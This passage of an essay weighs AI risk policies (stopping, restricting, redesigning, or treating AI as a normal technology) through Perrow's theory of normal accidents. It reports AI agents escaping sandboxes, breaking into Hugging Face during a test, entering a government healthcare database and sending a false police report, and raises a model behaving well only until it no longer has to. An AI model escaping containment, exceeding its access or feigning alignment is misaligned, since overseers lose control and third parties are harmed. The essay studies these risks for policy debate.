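Neural networks may not always be opaque. A reactor's decay heat follows from physics, but a network's opacity depends on what researchers know today. Someone may find a way to explain today's networks, or build a kind of AI that is easier to understand. New technology can be simpler than what it replaces. Perrow notes that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine.

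Copying is a more lasting problem. A thief could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the developer limited outgoing data to one megabit a second, copying it would take about three months. This is the best kind of decoupling, because a simple limit gives staff time to notice the theft and stop it.

Once a copy of the model leaks, the limit is useless. A reactor's decay heat fades, but a stolen model works as well after three years as on the first day, and cheaper computers will let more people run it. Bianchi and colleagues make the related point that freely available AI can fail anywhere in the world instead of at one site.

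Copying is a problem for abandonment too. A government can close a reactor and guard the fuel until it cools, but it can't recall every copy of a model. A ban would do more to prevent the training of stronger models, because that takes large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could look for.

### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the charity Karnofsky assessed in 2012, since renamed. They argue that developers grow AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, and so can't choose its goals precisely. They think a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, and humanity would die because those goals would be incompatible with human survival. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one. Yudkowsky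 and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't reach for repairs. They want an international agreement to stop work towards superintelligence.

If they are right, success with current sandboxes is weak evidence that sandboxes will contain future models. OpenAI rebuilt a service after its agents had escaped through it, and the agents soon found another way out. A far more capable agent might find a way out that people never noticed.

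But those agents left traces, and the damage was limited. If AI becomes more capable in small steps, people may see many survivable failures before a fatal one, and they can stop when the safeguards begin to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest if capability jumps suddenly, or if a model behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to.

The nonprofits' lawsuit relies more on what the companies have already said and done. The complaint alleges that developers have no reliable way to control their models, and cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". It also cites reports that AI agents entered an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices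 the nonprofits call unlawful include developing superintelligence and having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. As of 13 November 2026, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

The 25% estimate is an executive's opinion, and a developer may benefit from describing its product as immensely powerful. But Shuttle managers were far more optimistic than their engineers, while here the head of a company is warning about his own industry. That makes his warning harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that 25% is accurate.

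### The case for restriction

People who want restrictions can accept much of this without giving up translation software. They can forbid particular uses, such as letting an agent run a power grid alone, or forbid models above a certain level of ability. They only have to judge that the danger is concentrated in part of the technology and that people can do without that part for now, which they can do without knowing whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

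DNA research is an encouraging precedent. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine genetic material from unrelated species, and some worried that they might create an infectious organism. *Normal Accidents* describes how one of them, Robert Pollack, phoned the biochemist Paul Berg, who was angry at first and then concerned. In April 1974 a group of scientists met and asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975 scientists at an international conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could continue, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The precautions included using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

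AI has no good equivalent of those bacteria, because a copied model runs just as well on someone else's computer. Dangerous work is also harder to separate from safe work in AI than in biology. A biologist can skip one experiment and do another, but the same general model may translate a letter, repair software and break into a database. Restricting how a model is used therefore depends on controlling everyone who has it. Restricting ability avoids that problem if nobody builds a model that exceeds the limit, but it requires a good measure of ability, and perplexity has serious flaws.

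### The case for redesign

Dulac, Marais and Leveson, the engineers who think Perrow was too pessimistic, argue that if people had to resolve every uncertainty before using a risky system, most such systems would have to shut down and society would lose important services. This is a good reason not to demand complete understanding first. Engineers can rule out particular accidents without it. For example, a payment agent with no access to the main bank account can't empty it, whatever goes wrong inside the model.

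This is a strong argument for redesigning today's agents. It is weaker for a technology whose first catastrophe could leave no chance to fix the design, because engineers usually improve their designs by learning from accidents, as they did before the Shuttle flew again after *Challenger*.

Bianchi and colleagues go further and write that abandoning AI is "not an option", because hopes for a better future usually involve it and the technology is too closely tied to future economic development. These reasons show that stopping would mean giving up a lot, but not that it would be impossible or wrong. They also wrote in 2022 that they expected no fatal risks from AI any time soon. If the possible harm is modest, redesign is clearly the better choice, but how large that harm could be is the hardest part of Perrow's question, and they assume the answer.

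### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject drastic measures for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. ("Normal" here is unrelated to Perrow's normal accidents.) They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and people and organisations adopting those products. Even if methods improve suddenly, people still have to build products, change their habits and reorganise their work. American factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around it.

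Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes are most serious. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If adoption is slow, institutions have time to respond and can make society more resilient instead of trying to stop development. Drastic measures could then do more harm than good.

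One of their own examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The case shows why hospitals should be slow to adopt complex models, but also that some adopted a bad one.

The events of 2026 are a bigger difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it, so the speed of technical progress matters less. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and adopting AI slowly doesn't protect an organisation if someone else's AI can break in. But the victims recovered and the developers changed their methods, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect society to cope with a normal technology.

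### What would change people's minds

Each view depends on a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong:

| View | What has to be true | What should count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | People will not be able to control much more capable models | Developers correctly predict how each stronger model behaves, even when outsiders try hard to prove them wrong |
| Restrict | People can separate the dangerous part and enforce the limit | Permitted models cause a catastrophe, or companies cross the limit unnoticed |
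| Redesign | Safeguards contain failures and survive competition | Agents keep getting through, or audits find companies loosening the safeguards |
| Treat AI as normal | Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond | AI does severe harm before release, or to many organisations that never adopted it |

Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. It would help if the others did the same. Unless both sides agree on a test in advance, supporters of redesign can answer every escape by promising a better sandbox, and supporters of stopping can dismiss every success by saying the model was still too weak to be dangerous.

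An auditor could find out within a year whether companies are loosening their safeguards. But nobody can safely test whether people would survive losing control of a superintelligence, so anyone deciding whether to build one has to rely on predictions based on weaker models.

Under that uncertainty, people should consider partly which mistake they could undo. If a ban on more capable models turned out to be unnecessary, developers could start again, though people who needed a medicine in the meantime might have died. Nobody could undo an extinction. That is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence before building superintelligence than before letting an agent sort invoices. Redesign sufficiently answers the case for abandonment for the invoice agent, provided someone checks that the safeguards stay on, but it doesn't yet do so for superintelligence.
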